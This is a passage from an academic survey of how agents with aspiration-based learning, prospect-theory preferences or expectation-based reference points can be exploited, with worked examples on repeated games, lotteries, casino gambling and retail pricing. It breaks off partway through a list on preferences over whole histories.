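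In *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) explain why such simple players resist defecting in a related model, where thresholds stay fixed but must match the average payoffs they lead to. Suppose both thresholds are close to 2 and one player tries defecting. That player gets 3 and becomes more inclined to defect again. The other gets 0, so it also becomes more inclined to defect. Once both defect, each gets 1, both are dissatisfied, and both drift back to cooperation. The defector's gain is therefore short-lived, even though neither player intends to punish the other.

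The protection depends on where the threshold lies. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) includes an analysis of players with fixed thresholds who switch whenever they are dissatisfied. With the payoffs above and leaving aside occasional mistakes, they behave as follows.

| Fixed threshold | When the player switches |
|---|---|
| below 0 | never |
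| between 0 and 1 | only after cooperating with a defector |
| between 1 and 2 | after cooperating with a defector, or after both defect |
| between 2 and 3 | always, unless it has just defected against a cooperator |
| above 3 | every round |

Two players with thresholds between 1 and 2 settle into cooperation. But against an opponent that always defects, such a player is never satisfied, so it alternates between the two actions and averages 0.5, while the opponent gets 3 every other round. With a threshold between 0 and 1, it would settle on defecting and get 1. Lowering the threshold therefore helps against a constant defector, but not if it falls below 0, because a player with a negative threshold who starts by cooperating will go on cooperating forever.

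The simulations in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) are consistent with this. A learner with a moving threshold did better against constant defectors than generous tit-for-tat did, a strategy that copies the other player's last move but sometimes forgives a defection. The learner also cooperated reliably with others of the same type, provided its threshold did not adapt too fast. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* that, in a model where thresholds adjust between rounds, any lasting pair of actions gives each player at least the payoff it could have secured on its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this payoff is 1, so a defector cannot hold such a learner at 0 permanently.

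A moving threshold also has advantages for an agent with no opponent. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, Börgers and Sarin (2000) point out that a threshold set too high leaves an agent dissatisfied with even its best option, and that moving the threshold towards actual payoffs can fix this. But they also identify a drawback, probability matching, where the agent chooses options roughly as often as they succeed. Suppose exactly one of two slot machines pays each time, and it is the left one 70% of the time. Always playing the left machine wins 70% of the time, while matching wins only 58%. This loss recurs for as long as the agent plays, but it comes from a bias rather than a cycle of trades.

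### Thresholds set by rivals

Dixon applies the threshold that follows rivals to an economy of many identical markets with two firms each. Every firm wants to earn at least the economy's average profit, because investors would otherwise replace its managers or take it over. A firm keeps its strategy if it earns that much and otherwise tries something else, with at least a small chance of picking any strategy. Dixon proves that if some markets collude at any time, the share of colluding markets tends to 100%.

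This follows from the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The average payoff can never exceed 2, so two firms that cooperate, earning 2 each, are always content. A firm that cooperates with a defector earns 0 and looks for another strategy, and two defectors do the same once the average exceeds 1. Every other kind of market keeps changing until it happens to reach collusion, and then it stays there. Nobody exploits these firms, but their customers pay more because of the collusion.

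The proof assumes that two firms can share the highest joint profit equally. If a lone defector earns 6 instead of 3, the average profit can exceed 2, so even colluding firms become dissatisfied. Under random switching, firms then collude in only an eighth of the markets at any time. Collusion also breaks down if one firm in each market is slightly less efficient but still needs the average profit to be satisfied, because that firm can never be satisfied.

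Which rivals a firm looks at matters just as much. Dixon contrasts his result with a model by Vega-Redondo in which firms imitate the most successful competitor in their own market. There, the firm that produces more earns more, the others copy it, and the market ends up fully competitive.

An opponent can sometimes exploit imitation directly. In *Unbeatable imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) study a player that copies its opponent's last action whenever the opponent earned more. They call it a money pump if the opponent can pull ahead without limit, although no trades take place. They prove that this is possible if and only if the difference between the two players' payoffs has the structure of rock–paper–scissors. In that game, an opponent who beats rock with paper knows that the imitator will play paper next. The opponent therefore plays scissors, then rock, and wins every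 round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains on the imitator only once, because the imitator defects from then on. According to the working-paper version, imitation is also safe in price competition and in public goods games.

### Wearing a threshold down

A learner that stays with a winning action and shifts after a loss is predictable even if its threshold never moves. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) describes how to win nearly every round against several predictable kinds of player, including one that moves to the next action in a fixed order whenever it loses. That method exploits the switching rule, but a more patient opponent might try to lower the learner's threshold for a win.

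Napel's model suggests how this could work. A proposer can offer an equal split of 2 each, which the responder always accepts, or keep 3 and offer 1. If the responder rejects the low offer, both get nothing. Both players follow the averaging rule. Without random jolts, the proposer may keep making the low offer and the responder may keep rejecting it forever, with both content to get nothing. With rare jolts and slow adaptation, this outcome almost disappears, and in Napel's main simulation the players disagreed in only 1.5% of rounds. In further simulations, a player did better the more slowly its threshold adapted. Each rejected offer lowers both thresholds, and whoever gives in first tends to end up with the smaller share.

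Now suppose the proposer deliberately makes only low offers. The responder starts with a threshold of 2 and rejects them. At a speed of 0.2, his threshold falls to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and then 0.82. An offer of 1 is now good enough, and once he tries accepting it, he keeps accepting. Compared with equal splits, she loses 8 over the four rejections and recovers it in eight rounds at 1 extra per round. At a speed of 0.05, she would need fourteen rejections. If his threshold were frozen at 2, he would never be content with 1 and would keep going back to rejection. If he accepted only half of her low offers, she would average 1.5 and do better with equal splits. She gains a permanently larger share from an adaptive responder, but he never goes through a cycle.

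No published model appears to study an opponent who deliberately lowers a learner's aspirations in this way. Napel remarks that people playing against satisficing machines might discover the machines' "inherent exploitability", but he leaves this to future experiments. In his model, a player whose threshold happens to drop usually loses nothing, because the other player cannot see the drop and isn't looking for one.

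The closest results concern a different kind of learner, the no-regret learner, which in the long run does at least as well as the best single action would have done. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* proves that an opponent cannot reliably steer such a learner to the outcome he wants if he knows only that it is a no-regret learner. He also needs to know something about its payoffs or its algorithm. The proposer in the example needs to know less, since she can repeat the low offer until the responder accepts, but without knowing how quickly he adapts, she cannot tell in advance whether the wait will be worth it.

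## Formal models: what casinos and sellers can take from a prospect-theory agent

Freezing the reference point or the threshold stopped the cycles of trades described so far, but it protects an agent much less if she also weights probabilities as prospect theory describes. Whatever her reference point, she overvalues small chances of large prizes. A seller can charge her extra for those chances, and a casino can keep her playing long past the point where she planned to leave.

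### A ticket at any price

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) prove the most general result in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*. A firm that cares only about its expected profit can make that profit as large as it likes by choosing which gamble to offer a consumer with prospect-theory preferences. The result holds under conditions that virtually all versions of the theory in use satisfy.

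To see how this can happen, take a prize that costs the firm $1 on average, and let the prize grow while its probability shrinks in proportion. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains give these values:

| Prize | Chance of winning | Weight the consumer gives that chance | Value to the consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 18 | 3.2 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 277 | 12.0 |
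| $1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4,570 | 41.7 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 75,900 | 144.5 |

The firm's average cost is $1 in every row, but the value to the consumer grows by a factor of about 3.5 from each row to the next. The weight on a small chance p is close to p^0.61, and a prize of X dollars has value X^0.88. A prize X with chance 1/X is therefore worth about X^(0.88 − 0.61) = X^0.27, which grows without limit as X increases. He, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling*, use a condition of this kind to show when a gambler's best plan has unlimited value. With power functions like these, the condition holds whenever the value function's exponent is larger than the weighting function's.

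Now suppose the firm charges $100 for a ticket in the last row. Losing $100 has a value of −129.5, so the consumer buys, and the firm makes $99 on average. After the draw she is almost certainly $100 poorer. If her reference point has moved down to her new wealth, she faces the same choice again and buys another ticket. If it has stayed at her original wealth, she is even more willing to buy, because under diminishing sensitivity losing a second $100 lowers value by only 108.8.

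This comes close to a repeatable money pump, though the firm risks having to pay out. To sell a ticket for $1,000 while keeping the average payout at $1, it would have to offer, and be able to pay, a prize of about $120 billion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their curve from far more ordinary odds, so nobody knows whether it describes how people treat odds of one in a hundred billion. Azevedo and Gottlieb's other results suggest that the theory breaks down at the extremes. For any lottery there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer, so a monopolist has no best offer and standard models of competition have no equilibrium.

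A seller doesn't need astronomical prizes if the buyer has no loss aversion and values money in proportion to its amount. Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, show that the seller can then exploit any probability that the buyer overweights. Suppose she treats a 5% chance of winning as 13% and the 95% chance of losing as 87%. A bet that wins $100 with probability 5% and otherwise loses $14 is then worth about 82 cents to her, so she accepts it. The seller makes $8.30 on average. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand multiplies the seller's profit by a thousand, and the buyer still accepts.

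Liu and colleagues also describe a version with many small rounds. The buyer states what an item is worth to her, and the seller offers one slightly unfavourable bet after another until he has collected that amount, then gives her the item for free. She likes every bet and expects to come out ahead. With enough rounds, she almost always pays everything the item is worth to her.

### Banning lotteries

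Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, argues that forbidding lotteries while still allowing sales would not be enough to protect such agents. In his auction, the highest bidder gets the object and pays a large sum T if the second-highest bid is above a certain level. Otherwise the winner pays nothing, and losing bidders never pay. The rules contain no random draw, but bidders don't know each other's bids, so for each of them the auction is a gamble with a small chance of a very large payment.

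Hinnosaar proves that the seller's profit has no limit if the effect of each further dollar of loss on buyers keeps shrinking towards zero. The same diminishing sensitivity to losses made cycles possible in Munro and Sugden's three-bundle example. Hinnosaar's result doesn't require probability weighting. For example, a buyer might have Tversky and Kahneman's value function, treat probabilities correctly, and value an object as much as a gain of $100. To get the object, she would accept a 5.9% chance of having to pay $1,000, which costs her $59 on average, or a 1-in-7,500 chance of having to pay $1 million, which costs her $134 on average.

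Profit grows slowly in this scheme, because doubling the average payment requires raising T more than 300-fold. Hinnosaar concludes that the buyers' budgets are the main limit, and he knows of no seller who runs such an auction. Overweighting small probabilities protects the buyer here, because she gives the unlikely bill more weight. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights for losses, she would accept only about a 1-in-400,000 chance of the $1 million bill, or $2.45 on average. Hinnosaar extends his theorem to weighted probabilities under an adjusted condition, which he says essentially all the usual functional forms meet. With these estimates, however, the seller gains nothing in this simple calculation.

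Fixing the price protects the buyer better than banning lotteries. Liu and colleagues study sellers who charge a fixed price for a random selection of goods. If the bundles are nested, so that each larger one contains all the smaller ones, the seller earns no more from a buyer who misweights probabilities than from one who doesn't. If the payment can also be random, the gap between the two revenues can again be arbitrarily large, even if the seller never pays the buyer anything.

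### Five even bets

Most casino gambles are much less lopsided than a lottery, and a loss-averse person should turn down an even bet. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009) explains why such a person may still enter a casino. The gambler in the model can make up to five even bets of $10 and can leave after any of them. He judges the evening by his total win or loss relative to the wealth he arrived with, and this reference point stays fixed.

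In one of Barberis's examples, the value function has an exponent of 0.95, λ is 1.5, and the weighting is somewhat stronger than in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates (a parameter of 0.5). The gambler would refuse a single bet. But he can plan to leave if he loses the first bet or if his winnings later fall back to zero, and otherwise to play all five. This turns even bets into something like a lottery ticket:

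| Result of the plan | Chance | Weight | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$10 | 50% | 35% | −4.73 |
| $0 | 31% | – | 0 |
| +$10 | 6% | 3% | 0.27 |
| +$30 | 9% | 8% | 2.07 |
| +$50 | 3% | 13% | 5.39 |

The total is 3.00, so he goes in. More than two thirds of the value on the gain side comes from the 3% chance of winning five times in a row.

Once he starts playing, the probabilities change, and so do the weights he gives them. Suppose he wins the first four bets. He had planned to play the fifth, but the chance of reaching $50 is now 50%, which he underweights at 35%. Leaving with $40 is worth 33.3 to him and playing on is worth 30.9, so he leaves. He had also planned to leave if he lost the first bet, but when that happens he plays on. If he is $40 down after four bets, leaving is worth −49.9 and playing on is worth −46.3, so he plays the fifth. He does roughly the opposite of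 what he planned, stopping when he is well ahead and playing to the end when he is behind.

Barberis checked 8,000 combinations of the three parameters. The naive gambler enters the casino for 1,813 of them, and in all of these cases he stays longer when losing than when winning. In 1,021 of those cases, he had planned to do the opposite. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, he refuses to enter a casino that allows five bets but would enter one that allows 26.

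This is dynamic inconsistency, and it costs the gambler nothing on average when the bets are fair. When Barberis lowered the chance of winning to 46%, the naive gambler usually played longer than a gambler who kept to the plan, and therefore lost more.

### The gambler who never stops

Barberis's gambler can place at most five bets. Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, remove this limit. In their model, wealth moves continuously and at random, as in standard models of share prices, and the agent can leave at any moment. They prove that a naive agent never leaves, however unfavourable the game, if his probability weighting is strong enough relative to his loss aversion.

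The exact condition is that at least one win probability p satisfies both of these inequalities, where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses:

- w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp)
- w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp)

With p = 0.05 and λ = 2.25, the weight on the 5% chance of a gain must exceed 0.106, and Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives 0.132. The weight on the 95% chance of a loss must be below 0.894, and the formula gives 0.850, so both inequalities hold. At p = 0.10, the weight on the gain would have to exceed 0.200 but is only 0.186, so the condition fails, but one suitable probability is enough. Ebert and Strack put the upper limit on p at 7.2%, using a single weighting curve for gains and losses.

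Suppose the gambler has $100 and is about to leave. He considers a plan to keep playing until he either falls to $99.99 or reaches $100.19. In a fair game he reaches $100.19 first with probability 5%, since a 5% chance of winning 19 cents balances a 95% chance of losing 1 cent. For such small sums, the value function is approximately straight on each side of the reference point. The gain then adds 0.132 × 19 = 2.50 and the loss subtracts 2.25 × 0.850 × 1 = 1.91. He values the plan more than leaving, so he stays.

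Most of the time he soon has $99.99, where he had planned to leave. But by the same reasoning as before, he now prefers a new plan, with thresholds at $99.98 and $100.18, to leaving. The same thing happens if he wins. He always plans to stop at some point, but he replaces each plan when he gets there. If the game is unfavourable and ends when his money runs out, he loses everything with probability one.

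Unfavourable odds don't deter the agent because he can set his stopping thresholds as close together as he likes. Over very small distances, random ups and downs outweigh the drift towards losses, so the chance of reaching the upper threshold first is almost the same as in a fair game.

The example has to be adjusted for Tversky and Kahneman's own value function, which stays curved however small the sums are. With an exponent of 0.88, a 5% chance of winning 19 cents does not quite outweigh the loss, but a 1% chance of winning 99 cents does, contributing 3.15 against 2.13 for the loss. Ebert and Strack treat this function separately and reach similar results.

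The same theorem applies to someone who holds an option, meaning the right to make an investment at a set cost. Even if exercising it today would bring a sure profit, the naive agent keeps waiting and ends up with nothing.

Neither case is a money pump in the strict sense. Ebert and Strack stress that no malicious third party has to manipulate the agent. The gambler also never completes a cycle of swaps, and he might win at each step. But he eventually loses all he has, whereas most money pumps take a small fee per round.

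### Why freezing the reference point doesn't help

Ebert and Strack's theorem holds wherever the reference point is. The reference point may stay at the gambler's original wealth or move with his results, as long as he treats it as fixed when he decides. The two-threshold plan shows why. The table gives the plan's value in each position, counting a gain of one cent as 1.

| Gambler's position | Contribution of a 5% chance of +19 cents | Contribution of a 95% chance of −1 cent | Total |
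|---|---|---|---|
| At his reference point | 2.50 | −1.91 | 0.59 |
| Ahead of it | 2.50 | −0.87 | 1.63 |
| Behind it | 6.42 | −1.91 | 4.51 |

The gambler stays in the first row if his reference point follows his wealth. If it stays fixed at $100, he moves to the last row as soon as he starts losing, and there he is more willing to keep playing because he sees a possible win as recovering a loss. Loss aversion discourages him most when his wealth is exactly at the reference point.

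Barberis's gambler also has a frozen reference point, but he still abandons his plan because the probability of each result changes during the evening, and so does the weight he gives it. A gambler who weighted probabilities correctly would not have this reason to change his mind. Ebert and Strack show that, without probability weighting, even a person with a strong taste for risk would leave some games, provided the games were unfavourable enough and their results did not vary much. They also note that models with a curved value function and loss aversion but no weighting make reasonable predictions about trading, including the disposition effect (investors' tendency to sell winning shares sooner than losing ones).

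The theorem does leave out reference points that depend on what the agent expects to do later.

### What could make the gambler stop

In Barberis's model, a sophisticated gambler who cannot commit to a plan usually stays out of the casino, because he foresees that he will keep gambling when losing and leave when winning. That behavior would give him a small chance of a large loss, a chance he overweights. He enters for only 753 of the 8,000 parameter combinations, all far from Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

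If he can bind himself, for instance by leaving his bank card at home, he enters exactly when the naive gambler does and then carries out the plan, as a resolute gambler would without needing to be bound. In these models, fixing the plan is therefore more useful than fixing the reference point. Barberis mentions an argument for keeping to the plan, which goes back to the economist Mark Machina, that someone who drops it after a loss is wrongly ignoring the risk he has already borne. But the gambler overweights the jackpot when he chooses the plan, and in a real casino he still loses on average even if he keeps to it.

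The range of available gambles matters too. In Barberis's casino, the agent can turn even bets into a lopsided gamble only while several bets remain, so near the end he leaves if he is ahead. But when Ebert and Strack replace the even bets with bets that win with probability 1/37, as on a single number in French roulette, an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's preferences never stops, whether his time is short or unlimited. Their result would not readily apply to large, nearly even bets, such as blackjack at $10,000 a hand.

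*Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context* (Henderson, Hobson and Tse, 2017) shows that a naive agent who can randomise may stop voluntarily. Tse (2016) works through the reasoning in a doctoral thesis. Suppose the gambler tosses a coin, leaving at once if it lands heads and following the two-threshold plan if it lands tails. His chance of winning 19 cents falls from 5% to 2.5%, but its decision weight falls only from 0.132 to 0.091. His chance of losing a cent falls from 95% to 47.5%, and its weight drops by almost half, from 0.850 to 0.438. The overall value rises from 0.59 to 0.75, so he prefers the coin toss to playing for certain, and he leaves at once half the time.

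This works only if the gambler obeys the coin. When it lands heads, the two-threshold plan still looks better to him than leaving, so he needs enough self-control to leave at that moment, though not enough to keep a resolution all evening. Improving on one plan also doesn't prove that the best plan includes stopping, so Tse solves two simplified examples completely and finds that, for a gambler at his reference point, the best plan includes a chance of stopping there.

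Randomisation seems to help least when the gambler is losing. In *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021) allow coin tosses in Barberis's casino, keep the stake at $1 and extend the game to as many as 20 bets. In their calculations, the naive gambler either stays out or keeps playing through his losses to the end. For a casino with no closing time, He and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a gambler who keeps to his plan is sure to stop before his losses pass a certain level, while a naive one may play on at any level of loss. The fixed stake matters here because it rules out the tiny bets on which Ebert and Strack's proof relies.

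Ebert and Strack regard the prediction that nobody ever stops as too extreme to be realistic. They take it as a sign that probability weighting and complete naivety shouldn't be combined in a model of behaviour over time, and they say it is an empirical question whether real markets offer gambles small and skewed enough for the prediction to hold. People leave casinos before they run out of money, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for them. Barberis's milder prediction, that people keep gambling through losses they had planned to avoid, is more plausible, and experimenters can test it by comparing when people plan to stop with when they actually do.

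## Formal models: reference points set by one's own expectations

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) gives the standard model of reference points set by a person's own expectations. A person in this model compares what she gets with what she recently expected to get, so a promise or an advertisement may be enough to move her reference point. Ebert and Strack's theorem about the gambler who never stops does not cover reference points that depend on what the gambler expects to do.

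Her utility has two parts. Consumption utility is the ordinary benefit of having goods and money, and it doesn't depend on a reference point. Gain–loss utility compares what she gets with what she expected, separately for each good and for money. In the simplest version, a gain of x adds ηx and a loss of x subtracts ηλx. The weight η sets how much gains and losses matter relative to consumption utility, and λ is again the strength of loss aversion.

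If she was unsure what to expect, she compares the result with each possibility and averages the comparisons. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 3, and she expected an even chance of $100 or $0 but receives $50. The money itself is worth 50, the comparison with $0 adds 25, and the comparison with $100 subtracts 75, so the $50 is worth nothing to her overall.

Kőszegi and Rabin leave out probability weighting, so none of the model's results depend on people overvaluing long shots. They also assume that the reference point adjusts more slowly than beliefs. Someone who has long expected $100, and learns five minutes before it is due that she won't get it, believes the news at once but still feels the loss when the time comes.

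### A purchase that confirms itself

Suppose a mug is worth $10 to a consumer who knows its price p, with η = 1 and λ = 3. Her decision depends on whether she expected to buy it.

| What she expected | Value of buying | Value of not buying | Highest price she pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to buy | 10 − p + 10 − 3p | 0 | $5 |
| To buy at price p | 10 − p | p − 30 | $20 |

If she did not expect to buy, the mug is a gain and the price is a loss that counts three times, in addition to the money itself. If she did expect to buy, she already counts the money as spent, and going home without the mug is the loss. In general, the price limit is the mug's value times (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) in the first case and times (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) in the second.

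At any price between $5 and $20, she buys the mug if she expected to and doesn't if she didn't, so whoever sets her expectation decides whether she buys. Kőszegi and Rabin note that car dealers sometimes promise a very low price and raise it once the customer is used to the idea of buying. But promising too low a price reduces the most a customer will pay. Someone who was certain of getting the mug for $8 would pay up to $14 if the price turned out to be higher, but only up to $12 if the seller had promised it for $4, because the real price would look worse by comparison.

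Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly, which restricts what they can expect. The theory uses three definitions:

- A **personal equilibrium** is a plan that she would want to carry out if she expected to carry it out.
- A **preferred personal equilibrium** is the personal equilibrium that gives her the highest expected utility, judged in advance.
- A **choice-acclimating personal equilibrium** is the option that is best when she expects that same option. It applies when she commits herself long before the outcome, so that her expectations have time to adjust to her choice. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, added this definition for decisions such as taking out insurance early.

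At $15, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria. Not buying is the preferred one, since it gives her 0 and buying gives her −5.

A person who settles for any self-confirming expectation can be money-pumped. Suppose an exploiter gets her to expect to buy the mug for $19. Buying is worth −9 and refusing is worth −11, so she buys. He then gets her to expect to sell it back for $6. Selling is now worth 6, while keeping the mug is worth 10 + 10 − 18 = 2, so she sells. She again has no mug but is $13 poorer, and he can repeat the process. The pump works only if she learns of the second offer after the first trade. If she had expected from the start to end up with no mug and $13 less, she would have refused to buy and counted the $13 as a gain.

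She is also safe if she chooses her own expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that when nothing is uncertain and gains and losses have constant slopes, the preferred equilibrium is the one that maximises consumption utility. She then buys the mug only for $10 or less and sells it only for $10 or more. Consumption utility is a fixed measure that rises with every trade, like the one that protects some of Munro and Sugden's agents. A seller who wants more than $10 from her has to introduce uncertainty.

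### A bargain as bait

Rosato (2013), in *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers*, shows how a shop can do this with a bargain that may run out. His numerical example uses η = 1 and λ = 3, and the version below puts it in dollars and takes a dollar off each price to avoid ties. The customer wants one television, and the shop sells two models.

| | Better model | Plainer model |
|---|---|---|
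| Worth to the customer | $600 | $400 |
| Cost to the shop | $360 | $200 |
| Price | $299 | $599 |
| Chance that she gets this model if she takes whichever is left | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |

The shop announces all this in advance, so it deceives nobody. The customer would like to plan to buy nothing, which would give her a utility of 0. But she knows she would not keep to that plan, because the shop has set the price of the better model just low enough that she would buy it. If she expected to buy nothing and found the better model at $299, buying it would be worth 600 − 299 + 600 − 897 = 4.

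She must therefore choose between buying only the bargain and buying whichever model is left. Either way she doesn't know what she will get or pay, and this uncertainty hurts her because losses weigh more than gains. Buying only the bargain is worth −261.9, because she may go home with nothing, while buying either model is worth −261.5, because she is sure of a television. She chooses the second plan and carries it out even if the bargain has gone. By then, paying $599 for a set she values at $400 is worth −574, but leaving without one would be worth −826.

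On average she pays $74 more than the televisions are worth to her. The shop loses money on every bargain but makes $284 per customer, compared with $240 from selling everyone the better model for $600. More bargains would make customers more attached to the idea of buying, so the shop could charge more for the plainer model, but fewer customers would be left to pay that price.

The customer accepts a deal that is bad for her when judged in advance, because she decides only after her expectation has formed. By then, buying is her best response. She could protect herself only by avoiding the expectation, and Rosato assumes that she cannot commit to staying away from the shop. If she could, by arranging to spend the day elsewhere, the scheme would fail.

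In Rosato's model, shops often use the more valuable product as the bait. On Black Friday 2011, the American electronics chain Best Buy advertised a limited number of 50-inch televisions for $599.99 and a similar set with a less sharp screen for $799.99. It had raised the price of the inferior set from $649.99 two weeks before Thanksgiving. This fits the model, though we cannot tell from the prices why customers bought either set.

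### Random sales

A shop with a single product can do something similar by varying the price. If the mug costs $6 every day, not buying is a personal equilibrium, and a customer may settle into it. If the shop instead charges $4.90 on one day in four, chosen at random, and $6 on the others, she would buy at $4.90 even if she had planned not to. She therefore expects a mug with some probability, which raises the most she will pay on other days to about $6.86. Buying at both prices is now the only equilibrium. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Koszegi and Rabin, 2004), an earlier version of their paper, gives this effect as a possible motive for some promotions.

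In *The impact of consumer loss aversion on pricing*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2004) developed the idea into a theory of sales, in which a firm cuts its price at random even though its costs never change. The sales benefit the firm most when customers would otherwise tend towards the equilibrium in which they don't buy.

The regular price can also exceed the product's value. If the shop sells the mug for $4.90 on one day in four and for $13 otherwise, buying only in the sale is worth −4.3 to the customer and buying at either price is worth −4.0. Never buying is again not a credible plan. Even under her favourite credible plan, which is to buy at either price, she pays about $11 on average for a mug worth $10. The overpayment accounts for about a quarter of her loss of utility, and the rest comes from the uncertain price.

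Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Regular prices and sales*, stress that loss aversion in their model leads a firm to create risk, whereas economists usually expect firms to shield loss-averse customers from it. The most profitable pattern has low sale prices that vary and a high regular price that stays the same, much as in supermarkets. This result depends on market power. In their model, firms choose fixed prices instead when they compete for customers before those customers form their expectations.

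Neither scheme is a cycle, because the customer ends up with a television or a mug that she values, although she pays too much for it. But the loss can recur with every purchase, and fully understanding the scheme does not prevent it. The victim of Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter also foresees the result and cannot avoid it.

### Refusing a free gamble

For a given outcome, a person in this model is always happier the less she expected, so she has a reason to keep her expectations low. She cannot tell herself to expect little, because her expectations have to match what will happen. But she can turn down opportunities before she starts to hope for them.

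Suppose η = 1 and λ = 4, and someone offers her a free ticket with an even chance of $100. She must decide long before the draw, so her choice is a choice-acclimating equilibrium. If she takes the ticket, she compares each result with the even chance she expected:

- The ticket's average payoff is worth 50.
- In a quarter of the comparisons she has won when she might have had nothing, which adds 100/4 = 25.
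- In another quarter she has nothing when she might have won, which subtracts 400/4 = 100.

The total is −25. Refusing the ticket and expecting nothing is worth 0, so she refuses, even though she can't lose money by taking it.

This happens whenever η(λ − 1) exceeds 2, which doesn't require an extreme λ. Because consumption utility counts gains and losses equally, an unexpected loss outweighs an equal gain by a factor of only (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η), which is 2.5 here. Matching Tversky and Kahneman's factor of 2.25 with η = 1 requires λ = 3.5, and she would still refuse the ticket. Presumably few people would turn down a free ticket, so either such decisions rarely work this way or estimates from unexpected losses overstate how much people suffer from disappointed hopes.

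An exploiter could charge her for not making the offer. If she had to decide at the last minute, she could not plan to refuse, because a ticket she did not expect would look like pure gain, worth 50 + 50 = 100. She would therefore expect to take it and end up with −25. She would rather pay $20 well in advance to make sure nobody offers it. She would then have what she had before, minus $20, like the agent who pays a dollar to keep A. The exploiter must be ready to hand over the ticket if she doesn't pay, at an average cost of $50.

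When she decides also affects how much she will pay for insurance. Suppose she faces a 50% chance of having to pay $100, a case that Kőszegi and Rabin discuss with a premium of $55. With η = 1 and λ = 3, her maximum premiums are as follows.

| When she decides | Highest premium she pays |
|---|---|
| At the last minute, having expected no loss and no premium | $50 |
| At the last minute, having planned for the risk and the premium | $67 |
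| Long in advance, with a binding commitment | $100 |

The average loss is $50, so an insurer does best by selling early. Buying early isn't a mistake by the buyer's own standards, since certainty spares her the fear of disappointment. But the gap between early and late decisions exposes her to a money pump. Suppose she commits to a premium of $90 and gets used to it. Just before the outcome, the insurer unexpectedly offers her $80 to cancel the policy. Keeping it is worth −90 to her, while cancelling is worth −50, since she would then have an even chance of doing $80 better or $20 worse than she expected. She cancels, and again faces her original risk but is $10 poorer. If she had known about the cancellation offer, she would have seen that the policy did not bind her and would not have bought it.

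### Which cycles the theory allows

Freeman (2016) shows in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices* that a reference-dependent model can fit any choices if it has no rule for what sets the reference point. In *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) asked what Kőszegi and Rabin's rule adds when each person makes a single choice. As Freeman states their result, personal equilibrium allows exactly those choices that can arise when a person can compare any two options and may choose, from a larger menu, any option that no other option beats.

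These comparisons need not be transitive. At $6, buying the mug and not buying it are both personal equilibria, and the same is true at $15. If this meant she was indifferent between each purchase and no mug, transitivity would make her indifferent between paying $6 and paying $15, but she prefers to pay $6. The exploiter who sold her the mug for $19 and bought it back for $6 took advantage of this. Personal equilibrium does rule out a strict cycle of three options, provided that every menu has an equilibrium. With all three on the menu, she would abandon whichever option she expected to choose, so she would not follow through on any plan.

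Choosing the preferred equilibrium eliminates the gap for the mug, where nothing is uncertain, but choices between gambles can still be intransitive. Freeman gives an example with η = 1 and λ = 3.

| Option | Payoff | Value if she expects it |
|---|---|---|
| P | $1,000 for sure | 1,000 |
| Q | even chance of $2,900 or nothing | 0 |
| R | 50% nothing, 25% $2,000, 25% $4,100 | −262.5 |

When she chooses between P and Q, both plans are credible, and she chooses P because it has the higher value. Both plans are also credible when she chooses between Q and R, and she chooses Q. When she chooses between P and R, however, she cannot plan on P. If she expected P, R would be worth 1,050 to her, and she knows that she would switch, so she has to settle for R. She therefore chooses P over Q, Q over R, and R over P, which is a strict cycle.

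An exploiter can therefore run the three-option pump on her. She pays $10 for each swap, trading P for R, R for Q and Q for P, and ends up back at the sure $1,000 with $30 less. The exploiter must announce the offers one at a time and give her time to adjust her expectations to each. If she knew about all three in advance, she would plan to stop at Q, having paid $20. This would avoid the cycle but still leave her far worse off, by her own valuation, than if she had heard no offers and kept P.

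Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge in the 2004 version of their paper that their theory violates the rule against cycles that other models of reference dependence impose. They wanted to describe how people behave and did not treat such rules as requirements. Experiments can test whether people's expectations affect their valuations in this way.

A choice-acclimating agent avoids the cycle. It ranks each option by the value that option has when the agent expects it, and Freeman shows that such a ranking is always transitive. Here the agent ranks P above Q and Q above R, so it keeps the sure $1,000 when offered Q or R. But to do this it must commit to P before it can take R, and the same ranking method also leads it to refuse the free ticket.

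## Philosophical argument: can preferences over whole histories excuse the cycle?

An agent that trades in a circle has lost something only if A bought back is no better than A never sold. Someone defending the agent can deny this. Suppose a woman gets used to whatever hangs on her wall and stops noticing it after a year. She owns a landscape. A dealer lets her swap it for a portrait, a year later swap the portrait for a still life, and a year after that swap the still life for her old landscape, at $100 per swap. She ends up with the landscape and $300 less. But she may rank the possible histories like this, from best to worst:

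1. landscape, portrait, still life, landscape again, with $300 paid
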